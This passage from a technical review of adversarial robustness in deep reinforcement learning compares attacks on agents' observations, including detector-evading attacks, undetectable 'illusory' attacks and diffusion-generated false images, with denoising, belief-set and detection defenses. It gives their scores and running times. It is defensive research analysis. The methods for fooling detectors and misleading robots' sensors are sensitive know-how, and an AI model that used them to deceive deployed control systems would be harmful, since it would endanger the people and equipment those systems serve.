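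The attack's objective may also have been wrong. The main text says the attacker should reduce the difference between an observation and the detector's reconstruction of it, since a large difference raises the alarm. In the appendix formulas, the attacker instead increases the difference between the reconstruction and the true observation. If the experiments used those formulas, the attacker was not directly trying to stay below the alarm threshold and may have set off extra alarms.

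The printed formulas also have no weights to balance their terms. The TD3 policy for HalfCheetah earns nearly 10 points per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its Q-values would be close to 1,000. The detector's term is normally a fraction of 1, so it would have almost no effect on the Q-function attack. Xiong and colleagues report only returns for the adaptive attacks, not detection rates, so it is unclear whether any of them evaded the detector.

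The learned attacker trains on reward alone, so it avoids the problems with gradients and weights. Its knowledge of the defense changed the return by only about 1% on average, and the largest loss was 16%. This is somewhat better evidence for the defense. However, the attacker chose each perturbation from the current observation only, while both defensive networks keep a memory of earlier observations, so it lacked some of the information that determined a perturbation's effect.

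An attacker can use whichever version works better, so the lower of the two returns is the more useful figure. On that basis, knowledge of the defense lowers the worst return over all attacks for four of the ten policies:

| Robot and policy | Worst return, unaware attacks | Worst return, either version |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,615 | about 2,200 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 1,393 | about 1,170 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8,174 | about 7,690 |
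| Ant, TD3 | 2,137 | about 1,770 |

For the other six, attacks designed without knowledge of the defense did at least as much damage as those designed with it. All ten worst returns are only upper limits on what the policies would earn against a better attack.

### Evading the curvature detector

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested SO-INRD, their detector based on the curvature of the policy's loss, more thoroughly. They first tried feature matching, which Tramèr and colleagues recommend for attacking detectors. The attacker searches for a perturbed screen on which the policy network's outputs match those for a clean screen where the policy prefers a different action. Feature matching reduced the older odds-based test's detection rate to less than 2%.

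In their other attempt, they extended the Carlini–Wagner attack to also minimize L, the curvature statistic that SO-INRD measures. Computing L involves the sign of a gradient, which jumps between −1 and 1, so they used BPDA. They also tried a smooth version without the sign, but it worked much worse.

The table shows the percentage of perturbed screens that SO-INRD caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

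| Game | Carlini–Wagner, unaware | Feature matching | Carlini–Wagner, aware of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid | 91.0 | 88.2 | 65.0 |
| Road Runner | 98.8 | 86.3 | 84.9 |
| Alien | 94.5 | 90.2 | 44.5 |
| Seaquest | 72.3 | 95.5 | 38.1 |
| Boxing | 85.6 | 98.8 | 71.0 |
| Pong | 85.0 | not reported | 71.2 |
| Robotank | 71.3 | 89.8 | 65.7 |

Feature matching barely helped the attacker. In Seaquest, Boxing and Robotank, its perturbations were easier to detect than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack designed without knowledge of the detector. Targeting L directly was more effective, raising the average share of perturbed screens that the detector missed from about 15% to 37%. The detector still caught most perturbed screens in five of the seven games. The simpler first-order version of the detector, which the attackers targeted by averaging over 50 noise samples, caught between 10%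 and 62%.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that perturbations that were harder to detect also misled the policy less often. They argue that this trade-off is fundamental, because a search that ends near a minimum tends to increase L. But they considered only settings at which the attack lost at most 10% of its effect, and detection in Alien still fell by half, so the trade-off in that game cannot be very steep. An attacker willing to give up more of the effect might avoid detection more often, but the paper gives no results for that case.

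Minimizing L is also an imperfect way to avoid an alarm, because SO-INRD flags a screen when L is too far below its normal average as well as too far above it. An attack that aimed for the average would match the test more closely. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tuned the weight on L over a wide range, which probably reduced this problem, but their detection rates may still be somewhat too high.

### What the attacks on BP-DQN and DP-DQN targeted

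Sun and Zheng define a robust policy as one that does best against the strongest attack on that policy, and their table-based algorithm follows this definition. It first computes the agent's pessimistic policy, then finds the perturbation that harms that policy most.

During training, the deep versions, BP-DQN and DP-DQN, use PGD to find a perturbation that would mislead a greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest Q-value for the observation it receives. These attacks do not account for the belief set, the denoiser or the defense's pessimistic choice of action.

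Sun and Zheng do not specify whether the attacks used for testing also ignored the defense. They describe PGD as minimizing Q(s, π(ŝ)), without stating whether π is the greedy policy or the complete agent. Their description of MinBest suggests the greedy policy, because it derives the action probabilities directly from the Q-values. Their public code should settle the question. Until someone checks it, the published scores are best read as results against attacks that may not have accounted for the defense.

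PGD and PA-AD may not have found BP-DQN's weaknesses in Gridworld. Under both attacks, the agent scored no lower at a budget of 0.5 than at 0.1, although an attack that had found them should have done visible harm with five times the budget.

In the corridor example with a pit in cell 9, suppose the robot is in cell 8 and the attacker wants a greedy policy to advance. The attacker reports cell 7, where advancing looks safe. The attack fails against a pessimistic robot whose belief set still includes cell 8, because that robot waits. An attacker who knows about the pessimism would instead try to keep a dangerous cell in the belief set, for example with a constant shift, so that the robot never moves. In the Gridworld, this could do more damage than luring the agent to the bomb, since an agent that runs out of time scores −100, while one that reaches the bomb after 20 steps scores about −70.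 Sun and Zheng report no attack that aims for this outcome.

An adaptive attack on DP-DQN must find a perturbation that still has an effect after denoising. The earlier contrast argument offers some reassurance in Pong because it already assumes that the attacker moves every relevant pixel toward the false screen. But it shows only that an ideal denoiser could recover the true screen from the perturbed image. The actual denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can search for inputs on which it makes mistakes.

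The standard version may not have been tested this way because the attack requires so much computation. Ten PGD steps with 20 random draws each, and 30 reverse steps per draw, would require 6,000 runs of the diffusion network for a single purified copy of one screen, plus the gradient computations. The fast version would be easier to test properly because it needs at most four reverse steps, so the same attack would take no more than 800 runs of its network.

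The published tests of the fast version also gave the defender information that it would not normally have. In Pong, Sun and Zheng chose the denoiser settings separately for each attack and budget. At a budget of 15/255, for example, the agent added noise with a standard deviation of 10/255 against PGD but only 1/255 against MinBest. In Freeway, the settings changed only with the budget. A real defender does not know which attack it will face, so a fair test would fix the settings in advance and let the attacker respond to them.

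### A limited search against DMBP

Yang and Xu included their denoiser, DMBP, in the test attacks. At each step, the attacker runs 20 random perturbations through the denoiser and picks the one that is most harmful after denoising. The attacker also knows the outcome of the denoiser's random draws before choosing, which a real attacker would not. This advantage is probably small because DMBP averages 50 runs.

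The random search is the weakness. Suppose each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings contributes equally to the harm, and the harm is proportional to the change. The best attack moves every reading by ε in the harmful direction, for a total of 17ε. The best of 20 random perturbations averages about 4.4ε, roughly a quarter of the maximum. Reaching half the maximum would take thousands of draws.

Computation is much less of an obstacle to attacking DMBP this way than to attacking DP-DQN. DMBP runs a small network for at most ten steps on a short list of numbers, so an attacker could differentiate through all the steps. Comparing such an attack with the random search would show how much of DMBP's measured protection is real.

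The search also plans only one step ahead, which favors a denoiser that uses history. In the corridor example, the robot's estimate weights the prediction from its last estimate by 0.9 and the new reading by 0.1. If an attacker can shift readings by 0.3 meters, one false reading moves the estimate by only 0.03 meters. A constant shift increases the error to about 0.20 meters after ten steps and 0.26 after twenty. Full shifts in a random direction at each step would produce a typical error of only 0.07 meters, because they partly cancel. Scoring each step separately therefore gives an attacker no reason to prefer the constant shift, which does far more harm over many steps.

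### Steering an agent that remembers

History helps an agent detect and correct isolated errors, but it also gives the attacker another target. A false reading can influence later decisions through the agent's memory, so an attacker can make harmless perturbations now to prepare for a harmful one later.

How much harm an attacker can do through the agent's memory depends on the type of memory. If ε is correct, the attacker can keep an exact belief set wide but can't remove the true state from it, whereas BP-DQN's learned guesses may leave out the true state. For example, if the robot is in cell 5 and every reading is 7, all 30 guesses might be close to 7. Choosing the best action for the worst of those guesses would not protect the robot from a danger next to cell 5.

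Sun and Zheng left attacks designed with knowledge of the defense as an open problem in 2024. The 2025 work on sensor deception discussed earlier addresses a related case, in which the attacker knows a robot's Bayesian belief update.

Sun, Zheng and two colleagues came closer to the original problem in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. One version of their attack, SHIFT-I, generates each false image to follow from the images the agent has recently seen, most of which may already be false, so it can build up a consistent but imaginary sequence of events. Another version, SHIFT-O, generates each false image from the true history. Neither version has to keep its changes within ε.

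They tested both versions in Freeway against an image version of DMBP and against DP-DQN. The original DP-DQN cleans each screen separately, but in these tests both defenses used a history of four steps. When the attacker actively tried to mislead the agent on up to a quarter of the steps, the average scores were:

| Defense | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|
| DMBP | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| DP-DQN | 28.0 | 7.4 |

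SHIFT-I did much more damage to both, but it also replaced the true images on the remaining steps with generated ones, whereas SHIFT-O left them unchanged. It is therefore unclear from the scores how much of the extra damage came from misleading the agent's memory. Still, neither defense's use of history was enough to protect it. An imaginary sequence can drift far from reality, and the agent could detect the deception if it received even one true observation before the harm was done.

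## Perturbations that pass for real observations

A denoiser pulls an observation toward what the environment normally produces, so it does not correct an observation that is false but looks normal. Suppose an attacker erases the ball from a Pong screen and redraws it elsewhere at its usual brightness. In the earlier Pong calculation, the attacker could change each pixel by only 15 brightness steps, and the true screen remained overwhelmingly likely. If the attacker can change a pixel by the full contrast of 149, each changed pixel favors the false screen over the true one by a factor of about e⁴⁹, so even a perfect denoiser would return the false screen unchanged.

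### When no detector can beat chance

A robot comes to a fork where a sign points left or right with equal probability. The dock is on the side the sign indicates, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. An attacker reverses the sign in the robot's camera image every time.

| | What the robot sees and does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | "left", goes left (half of runs); "right", goes right (half) | always 1 |
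| Attack | "left", goes left (half of runs); "right", goes right (half) | always 0 |

The robot goes the wrong way in every attacked run. Yet if a detector flags "left" runs with probability f₁ and "right" runs with probability f₂, it flags (f₁ + f₂)/2 of all runs, with or without an attack. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore catches only 1% of the attacks. More data or a larger network can change f₁ and f₂, but the detector will still flag attacked and unattacked runs at the same rate.

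A robot that observed its reward could detect the swap after the first run, because a reward of 0 never occurs without an attack. By then, it would already have missed the dock once.

Training against the attack does not solve the problem either. A robot trained with swapped signs learns to go the opposite way, which fails when there is no attack. If the attacker swaps a random half of the signs, the sign carries no information and no policy can earn more than 0.5 on average. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that perturbations that are too strong can make a task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from.

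The same limit applies to histories of any length. Let α be a detector's false-alarm rate and d the share of attacked histories it flags. Then

α ln(α/d) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − d)) ≤ KL(normal ‖ attacked),

where KL measures how far the distribution of attacked histories is from the normal one. If the two distributions are equal, KL is 0 and d must equal α. A small difference gives the detector only a small advantage: with a KL of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 3%, no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacked histories.

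### Illusory attacks

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) turns this limit into a method of attack. The attacker minimizes the agent's expected return while keeping KL at or below a chosen threshold κ. With κ = 0, the attack is "perfect" because no test on the agent's observations and actions can reveal it. This result depends on the assumption that the agent doesn't see its reward after training, which is realistic for many robots.

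Staying undetectable can limit the harm an attacker does. If the sign points left in two thirds of runs, swapping it every time would make "left" appear in only one third, which a detector could notice over many runs. The attacker can instead swap every "right" and half of the "left" signs. "Left" then still appears in two thirds of runs, and the robot goes wrong in two thirds of them instead of all. In an example from Franzmeyer and colleagues with the same probabilities but different rewards, the perfect attack lowers the expected return from 1 to 1/6, while an attack that ignores detection lowers it to 0.

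For longer tasks, they built perfect attacks as follows:

1. The attacker looks at the true starting state and shows the agent its mirror image. The starting states are symmetric, so the mirror image is just as common as the true state.
2. The agent chooses an action, which takes effect in the real environment.
3. The attacker puts the same action into a simulator, starting from the false state, and shows the agent the result.
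4. The attacker repeats this until the end of the run.

The agent controls a simulated robot that behaves normally, while the real robot receives actions meant for a different situation. The attack is undetectable only if the simulator matches the environment exactly.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained a less strict version with reinforcement learning. It compares each false observation with the one the environment would produce from the previous false observation and the agent's last action. A penalty on the difference grows whenever the recent average difference exceeds the limit. This version also has an ordinary attack budget of 0.2 on normalized observations.

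The tests used four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and controlling the robots HalfCheetah and Hopper. The detector, which Tom Haider and colleagues published in 2023, learns how the environment normally changes and scores each step by how unusual it is. A CUSUM rule then adds up the scores, with a threshold set to flag about 3% of unattacked runs. Each entry below gives the agent's average return and the share of runs the detector flagged.

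| Task | No attack | Learned optimal attacker | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

The detector flagged nearly every run under the ordinary attack, but flagged runs under illusory attacks about as rarely as normal runs. In CartPole, avoiding detection barely weakened the attack. In Hopper, the perfect attack reduced the return by less than a third, probably because every run starts in nearly the same pose, so the mirrored start differs little from the true one.

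The results for the learned attack are weaker evidence than those for the perfect attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the learned attack's limit in each task to the sensitivity of this detector, and another detector might catch the attack. No detector can catch the perfect attack if its only evidence is the agent's own observations and actions.

Ten graduate students also watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether the system behaved as in an introductory video. They marked 34% of the unattacked clips as suspicious, 32% of those with learned illusory attacks, and more than 80% of those with ordinary attacks. With only ten participants and CartPole clips of ten frames, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the unattacked clips and those with illusory attacks. People who watched for longer or knew the system well might be better at detecting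 these attacks.

These attacks are hard to extend to images because the attacker needs a simulator that generates realistic images. *CIVA* (2026) includes an adapted version that lowers the value of the agent's action while penalizing the distance between the perturbed image and a predicted clean one. This penalty makes each frame plausible, but it also prevents the attacker from building up a different sequence of events, the ability that made the perfect attack so effective.

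### How long detection takes

Even a slightly detectable attack will eventually be detected, but it may harm the agent first. *Balancing Detectability and Performance of Attacks on the Control Channel of Markov Decision Processes* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies this delay for an attacker who alters the agent's actions instead of its observations. The agent sees the true states, and the only sign of the attack is that these states do not follow from its chosen actions as they should.

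When false alarms are rare, the average delay before detection, in the worst case, is at least about

ln(T) / I,

where T is the average number of steps between false alarms and I is the information about the attack that each step provides. CUSUM comes close to this limit if it knows how the attack changes the probabilities. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps and I = 0.2, detection takes about 46 steps. An attacker who reduces I to 0.02 raises this to 460. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer, by contrast, increases the delay by only half.

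The formula also shows how useful a noisy reward would be at the fork. If going the right way earned the reward 90% of the time and going the wrong way earned it 10% of the time, the formula's *I* would be about 1.76 per run, and a detector with one false alarm per 1,000 runs would need about four runs. If those rates were 60% and 40%, it would need about 85 runs.

Russo and Proutiere tested their attack on a simulated warehouse that orders stock to meet uncertain demand. Their stealthy attacker altered the orders at random in a way that kept I low. The detector took about three times as long to find this attack as one that only limited the size of each change, although both did similar harm. A small change that never occurs normally can be more conspicuous than a large one that resembles ordinary variation in demand. These results are for altered actions, and Russo and Proutiere left attacks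 on observations for later work.

### Generating false images with SHIFT

SHIFT, the attack introduced in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* in November 2025, uses a diffusion model to produce the convincing images that an illusory attack would need. The model learns from unattacked play to generate the next image from the last four images and actions. During an attack, two adjustments guide each of its five reverse steps:

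1. The first changes the image so that the agent's response to it has a lower value in the true state.
2. The second makes the image easier for an autoencoder trained on real images to rebuild, which keeps it realistic.

SHIFT-O continues the true history and makes a local change, such as removing a pedestrian from a crosswalk. SHIFT-I continues the false images and can make a car that is still approaching the crosswalk appear to have crossed it. The attacker sees the true state and knows the policy and its defenses. When it attacks only some steps, it picks those where the agent's best and worst actions differ most in value.

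The table shows average scores over ten runs for the two diffusion defenses. Doom is a first-person shooter, and AirSim is a driving simulator in which the agent sees city traffic through a front camera.

| Environment and defense | SHIFT-O, every step | SHIFT-O, up to a quarter | SHIFT-I, every step | SHIFT-I, up to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DP-DQN | −20.6 | −9.2 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
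| Pong, DMBP | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 | −20.2 |
| Freeway, DP-DQN | 21.8 | 28.0 | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Freeway, DMBP | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| Doom, DP-DQN | −116 | 64 | −303 | −252 |
| Doom, DMBP | −185 | 65 | −302 | −256 |
| AirSim, DP-DQN | 18.8 | 17.8 | 4.8 | 10.5 |
| AirSim, DMBP | 20.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 | 9.4 |

Without an attack or a defense, a DQN scores 21 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway, 75 in Doom and 40.3 in AirSim. DP-DQN's score of about −21 in Pong is a complete collapse, since the same defense scored nearly 20 against noise of 15/255.

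In Freeway, DP-DQN makes 29.0 crossings under PGD at 15/255 and 21.8 under SHIFT-O. The latter is close to the score of an agent that ignores the screen and always moves forward. Under SHIFT-I, DP-DQN makes only 10.6 crossings, so it would do better by ignoring the screen. SHIFT-O changes fewer of the agent's actions than a one-degree rotation of the screen (23% against 27%) but reduces crossings more, presumably because the actions it changes matter more to the score.

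In the driving simulator, SHIFT-O roughly halves the score and SHIFT-I removes most of it. The diffusion defenses still help against SHIFT-O, while SA-DQN scores only 5.4 and WocaR 5.2. Under SHIFT-I, the diffusion defenses do no better than the undefended agent, which scores 6.2.

SHIFT-O is much weaker when it can attack only a quarter of the steps. DMBP then loses little in Freeway and Doom, and it still scores 65 in Doom when the attacker can alter half of the steps. But in Pong, DMBP's score falls to about −0.6 with only 15% of steps under attack. SHIFT-I remains strong at the one-quarter limit, where it still replaces every image.

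Most of these comparisons omit the defended agent's score without an attack. One experiment, which used PPO policies protected by DMBP, includes it. On a simulated highway, the defended agent scored 22.5 without an attack and 16.8 under an ordinary attack. When every step was attacked, it scored 4.4 under SHIFT-O and 2.5 under SHIFT-I. In Pong, the corresponding scores were 21.0, 20.8, −12.3 and −20.0. The drop in score therefore comes from the attack, not from the defense itself.

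### How well SHIFT hides

The evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect is weaker than the evidence that it does harm. Its images have a reconstruction error of about 1.0 in Freeway, compared with 3.5 for PGD at 1/255. But the autoencoder that measures this error also guided the generation of the images, so a low error is expected.

Two other detectors measured how much consecutive screens differ, and neither detected SHIFT. They also missed PGD at 1/255 and a one-degree rotation, so they are not demanding tests. A classifier based on DIRE, a method for recognizing images made by diffusion models, flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated images but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's. It was trained only on real and ordinary generated images, so a defender might improve it by adding SHIFT's images to the training data.

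A detector like visual foresight, which predicts the next frame from past frames and actions, would be a harder test for SHIFT-O, because a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames should produce a large prediction error. SHIFT-I should be much harder to detect this way, since each of its images follows from the ones before.

Speed may also limit the attack. SHIFT needs about 0.2 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, which the paper describes as fast enough for real-time use. At that rate it can alter about five images per second, but the Atari agents in the visual-foresight experiments made 15 decisions per second. Faster hardware would remove this obstacle.

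### Rotated and shifted screens

An attacker can also exceed ε without knowing anything about the policy. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Ezgi Korkmaz applied the same simple change to every Atari screen. Rotating Pong by three degrees lowered an ordinary agent's score to −20.6, and shifting the picture by two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other lowered it to −21. Policies trained with RADIAL or a variant of SA-DQN also lost nearly all their performance under these two changes, in both Pong and Bank Heist. Blurring, however, severely hurt the ordinary agent in Bank Heist but barely affected the SA-DQN variant.

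A pixel-by-pixel measure overstates how much these images differ from the true ones. The ball and paddles keep their relative positions, and the game never draws a tilted court, so a denoiser has something to correct. In Pong, DMBP scored 14.6 under a one-degree rotation and 17.8 under a one-pixel shift, while SA-DQN scored −18 and −21. After further training on randomly rotated and shifted images, DMBP scored 20 under a three-degree rotation and 18.8 under the larger shift. In Freeway, however, it made only about one more crossing than an undefended agent.

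Extra training can work here because the defender knows what kind of distortion to expect and the original image is still recoverable. But a SHIFT-O image with the pedestrian missing contains no trace of where the pedestrian was.

### Changing the meaning, fitting the history, staying near the truth

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* proposes that current attacks on images meet at most two of three criteria. The first is changing the observation's meaning, which happens when the valid observation nearest to the perturbed one is not the true one. The second is fitting the history, which requires that this nearest valid observation could have followed from what the agent saw before. The third is staying near the truth, which requires that the agent's recent observations differ little from the true ones.

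| Attack | Changes the meaning | Fits the history | Stays near the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with a small ε | no | yes | yes |
| SHIFT-O | yes | imperfectly | yes |
| SHIFT-I | yes | yes | no |

Each attack has a weakness that a defender could exploit with some check. A denoiser handles PGD, a good predictor might detect SHIFT-O, and a single unperturbed observation is enough to detect SHIFT-I.

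The trade-off has been observed but not proved, and the paper leaves open whether a better attack could satisfy all three conditions. For simple sensors, a constant offset already does. If a robot's position sensor always reads 0.4 meters too high, every reading is a valid but wrong position, is consistent with the ones before it, and is close to the truth. Even in images, no earlier frame contradicts a small sign that appears only once.

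### What outside information can add

Combining history with purification helps as long as the false observations contradict other information the agent has. Sun and Zheng suggest that a belief based on history, together with pessimism, can withstand large perturbations that change the meaning of an observation. Their Gridworld results support this, but every false position in those experiments was within the ε that the belief set allowed for.

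A belief set is guaranteed to contain the true state only if the perturbation stays within ε. As in the corridor, a constant shift larger than ε can leave the true state out of the set without warning. Raising ε does not solve this problem for images. Moving the ball in Pong changes some pixels by 149 brightness steps, and an ε that large would allow almost any screen. The agent would then have to guard against nearly every position the ball could have reached.

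Recent theory has the same limit. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* assigns each valid observation a cell containing the images closer to it than to any other valid observation. It assumes that the perturbed image stays in the true observation's cell, so the true state can always be recovered in principle. The paper proves that the encoder, the part of the world model that compresses the image, must preserve the differences between states, because no predictor can restore them afterwards. Swapping the sign or moving the ball produces an image outside the cell, so the theory doesn't cover these attacks. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a defense tested against SHIFT.

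A known starting state removes the attacker's chance to lie about the first observation, which the perfect illusory attacks relied on. If every action also has a predictable result, the robot can work out its position from its own actions without the sensor. But if events are partly random, as in traffic, the attacker can report the starting state truthfully and lie about each later event. Knowing only the probabilities of the starting states guarantees that a best worst-case policy exists, but it doesn't ensure that the robot can detect an attack. The robot at the fork knows that the sign is equally likely to point either way and still can't detect the swap.

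An occasional trusted reading is more powerful if it arrives in time. Suppose the attacker needs 20 steps to cause a collision and cannot predict which steps will have a trusted reading. If each step has a 1% chance of a trusted reading, the agent gets at least one in time in 18% of attacks. At 10%, this rises to 88%. If the readings come on a fixed schedule, the attacker can attack just after one.

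The agent also has to know which observations to trust. When SHIFT-O attacked a quarter of the steps and left the other images unaltered, DP-DQN still scored −9.2 in Pong because it had no way to tell the real images from the false ones.

A second sensor can provide such a check at every step if it measures the same fact and the attacker doesn't control it. Counting wheel turns would reveal a false position but would not help at the fork, where the correct turn depends on which way the sign points. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third sensor allows a majority vote, as long as the attacker controls only one.

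Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software alone may not be enough and call for protecting the sensors and their connections. They also cite work on misleading a car's camera and laser scanner together, so using two kinds of sensor does not guarantee that they fail independently. A sensor that cryptographically signs its readings would stop an attacker from altering them on the way to the policy, but it would also sign a false reading caused by a laser aimed at the sensor.

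## Robustness, running time and requirements compared with training-based defenses

Training-based defenses do almost all their computation before deployment. Once trained, an SA-DQN agent makes each decision with one pass through its network, just as an undefended DQN does. Belief-state and denoising defenses add computation at every step, which can make them too slow for a robot. However, some of them can protect a policy without retraining it.

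Sun and Zheng measured the training hours and milliseconds in the table on one machine with an RTX 3090 graphics card. For comparison, an undefended DQN scores 21 in Pong, 34 in Freeway and 157 in Gridworld.

| Defense | What it needs | Where ε enters | New policy? | Return without attack | Training | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | Clean environment | Training | Yes | Pong 21, Freeway 30, Gridworld 21 | Pong 38 h, Gridworld 3 h | Pong 2.0 ms, Gridworld 1.6 ms |
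| WocaR | Clean environment | Training | Yes | Pong 21, Freeway 31.2, Gridworld −63 | Pong 50 h, Gridworld 3.5 h | Pong 1.6 ms, Gridworld 1.4 ms |
| BP-DQN | Clean environment, 30 recorded runs | Belief set | Yes | Gridworld 163 | Gridworld 9.1 h | Gridworld 5.2 ms |
| DP-DQN | Clean environment, 30 clean runs | Denoising strength | Yes | Pong 19.9, Freeway 28.8 | Pong 49.5 h | Pong 152 ms |
| DP-DQN, fast | Clean environment, 30 clean runs | Denoising strength | Yes | Pong 20.8, Freeway 31.2 | Pong 43 h | Pong 11 ms |
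| DMBP | Clean dataset, known first state | Denoising strength | No | Not in main results | 300,000 training steps | Up to 10 network steps in sequence |
| Detect-and-denoise | 10,000 or 20,000 clean runs, policy and value function | Alarm threshold, training attacks | No | 91–100% of undefended return | Two networks | One network, plus another after an alarm |
| SO-INRD | One clean run, gradients of the policy | Nowhere | No | Depends on the response to alarms | None | Two policy evaluations, one gradient |

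DMBP has the fewest requirements for a company that has bought a finished policy and can't look inside it. Yang and Xu's code trains the denoiser on recorded states and actions, and runs the policy only to monitor training. Detect-and-denoise and SO-INRD both require gradients through the policy.

The defenses also need very different amounts of clean data. Detect-and-denoise uses 10,000 runs of 1,000 observations each, or 10 million observations, which would take a real robot about 56 hours to record at 50 per second. DP-DQN's diffusion model needs only 30 runs. An engineer whose recordings are already faulty could try to repair them with Liu and colleagues' ADG before training DMBP.

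### Meeting a control deadline

In Pong, SA-DQN processed 502 frames per second, WocaR 635, DP-DQN 6.6 and its fast version 93. If each processed frame is one decision, DP-DQN takes about 152 ms per decision (1,000 / 6.6) and the fast version about 11 ms.

If a robot's controller must act every 20 ms, DP-DQN would need hardware almost eight times faster to keep up. Without it, a robot moving at 1 meter per second would travel 15 centimeters before the first action arrived. The fast version would meet the deadline, with 9 ms left for reading the sensor and moving the motors. DP-DQN is also too slow to play Pong in real time, where an agent that makes 15 decisions per second has 67 ms for each. The published scores don't reflect these delays, because a simulated game waits for the agent's next action.

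The 11 ms for the fast version may be too low. Sun and Zheng attribute its speed to using as few as one denoising step, but they used four against PGD at 15/255 in Pong. If the game and policy take about 2 ms and each denoising step about 9 ms, four steps would bring the total to roughly 37 ms. That would miss the 20 ms deadline in one of the tests where purification had its clearest advantage. The published speeds are also averages over five episodes, but a controller has to meet its deadline on every step.

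In Gridworld, BP-DQN ran at 192 frames per second, compared with 607 for SA-DQN and 721 for WocaR. Tracking and evaluating 30 guesses therefore adds less than 4 ms per frame, which most controllers could tolerate. These speeds are approximate. SA-DQN and WocaR should be equally fast because both use the same network structure as a plain DQN, but their measured speeds differ by about a fifth in Gridworld and a quarter in Pong.

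DMBP's running time depends mainly on how many steps must run one after another. Each decision takes up to ten steps, and a graphics card can process the 50 copies in parallel at each step. If each step took 1 ms, a figure assumed here for a small network, denoising would take up to 10 ms and meet the deadline. Filling in a missing sensor's readings would take at least 100 ms and miss it, because the process needs 100 steps, plus repetitions to make the filled-in readings fit with the rest.

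SO-INRD adds one policy evaluation and one gradient computation to the evaluation the agent already needs for each decision. A gradient typically takes about as long as two evaluations, so a decision takes roughly four times as long with the detector. A complete SA-DQN step took 2 ms on Sun and Zheng's machine, so a decision with the detector should take less than about 8 ms on a similar network.

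### What makes up the training hours

DP-DQN took 49.5 hours to train in Pong, with 1.5 spent on the diffusion model, 18 on a plain DQN and 30 on the robust policy. WocaR took 50 hours and SA-DQN took 38, but both trained for six million frames, while DP-DQN's robust stage covered only one million. That stage therefore took 30 hours per million frames, compared with 8.3 for WocaR and 6.3 for SA-DQN. The total times are similar only because DP-DQN's robust stage starts from a policy that can already play, so it needs fewer frames.

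In Gridworld, where every robust policy trained for one million frames, BP-DQN's robust stage took 7 hours, compared with 3 for SA-DQN and 3.5 for WocaR.

DP-DQN compares more favorably if the attack budget is uncertain. Sun and Zheng report that an SA-DQN or WocaR policy trained for a budget of 1/255 is ineffective at larger budgets. DP-DQN used one policy for all three of their budgets, whereas training a separate policy for each would take 114 hours with SA-DQN and 150 hours with WocaR.

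Most of DP-DQN's training may be unnecessary. In the one test that separated its parts, a plain DQN with purified screens did almost as well as the full method. An engineer who already has a DQN could therefore spend 1.5 hours training a diffusion model instead of 38 hours training an SA-DQN policy, but the agent would be slower whenever it runs.

### Does purification need to know ε?

Sun and Zheng's description of purification as agnostic to the attack budget holds for the policy, which was trained at 1/255 and then faced attacks fifteen times larger. It does not hold for the denoising strength, which they adjusted to the budget and, for the fast version in Pong, to the attack as well.

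In the fast version, one step replaces several of the 1,024 original diffusion steps, and the number replaced depends on the network. The table converts the fast version's steps to original steps and gives the standard deviation of the added noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack in Pong | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 steps, noise 3 | 16 steps, noise 5 | 32 steps, noise 10 |
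| MinBest | 8 steps, noise 3 | 8 steps, noise 1 | 32 steps, noise 1 |
| PA-AD | 32 steps, noise 2 | 32 steps, noise 3 | 96 steps, noise 10 |

The strongest setting undoes twelve times as many steps as the weakest, and the published scores don't show how any single setting would do in all nine cases. On Freeway, one setting would probably have worked throughout, because the noise was always 3 and the denoiser undid either 32 or 64 original steps.

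A defender could also use more denoising steps than the attack is likely to require. When Sun and Zheng varied the number of steps for the standard version in Freeway, under PGD at 15/255, too few steps gave poor protection but extra steps did not lower the score. If that holds elsewhere, the defender needs only an upper estimate of ε. But going from 10 steps to 30 would roughly triple the denoising time. It might also lower the return when there is no attack, a case for which Sun and Zheng don't list the fast version's settings, though they do for every attack.

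DMBP has the same problem, since an engineer has to set its number of diffusion steps by hand. In tests by Ada and colleagues, it did best when set for noise of 0.05 in the kitchen task, 0.15 in the medium maze2d, 0.25 in the large maze2d and 0.5 in the small antmaze. They chose these values by trying several on each perturbed task, which an operator can't do before the sensor fails. Their perturbations were constant offsets, which DMBP wasn't designed to handle, so the best setting may vary less under random noise.

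Purification therefore does not need an exact ε, but nobody has yet shown that it works without any estimate of ε. This requirement is still weaker than SA-DQN's, because changing the number of denoising steps takes seconds, while training a new policy takes days.

### Newer training-based defenses

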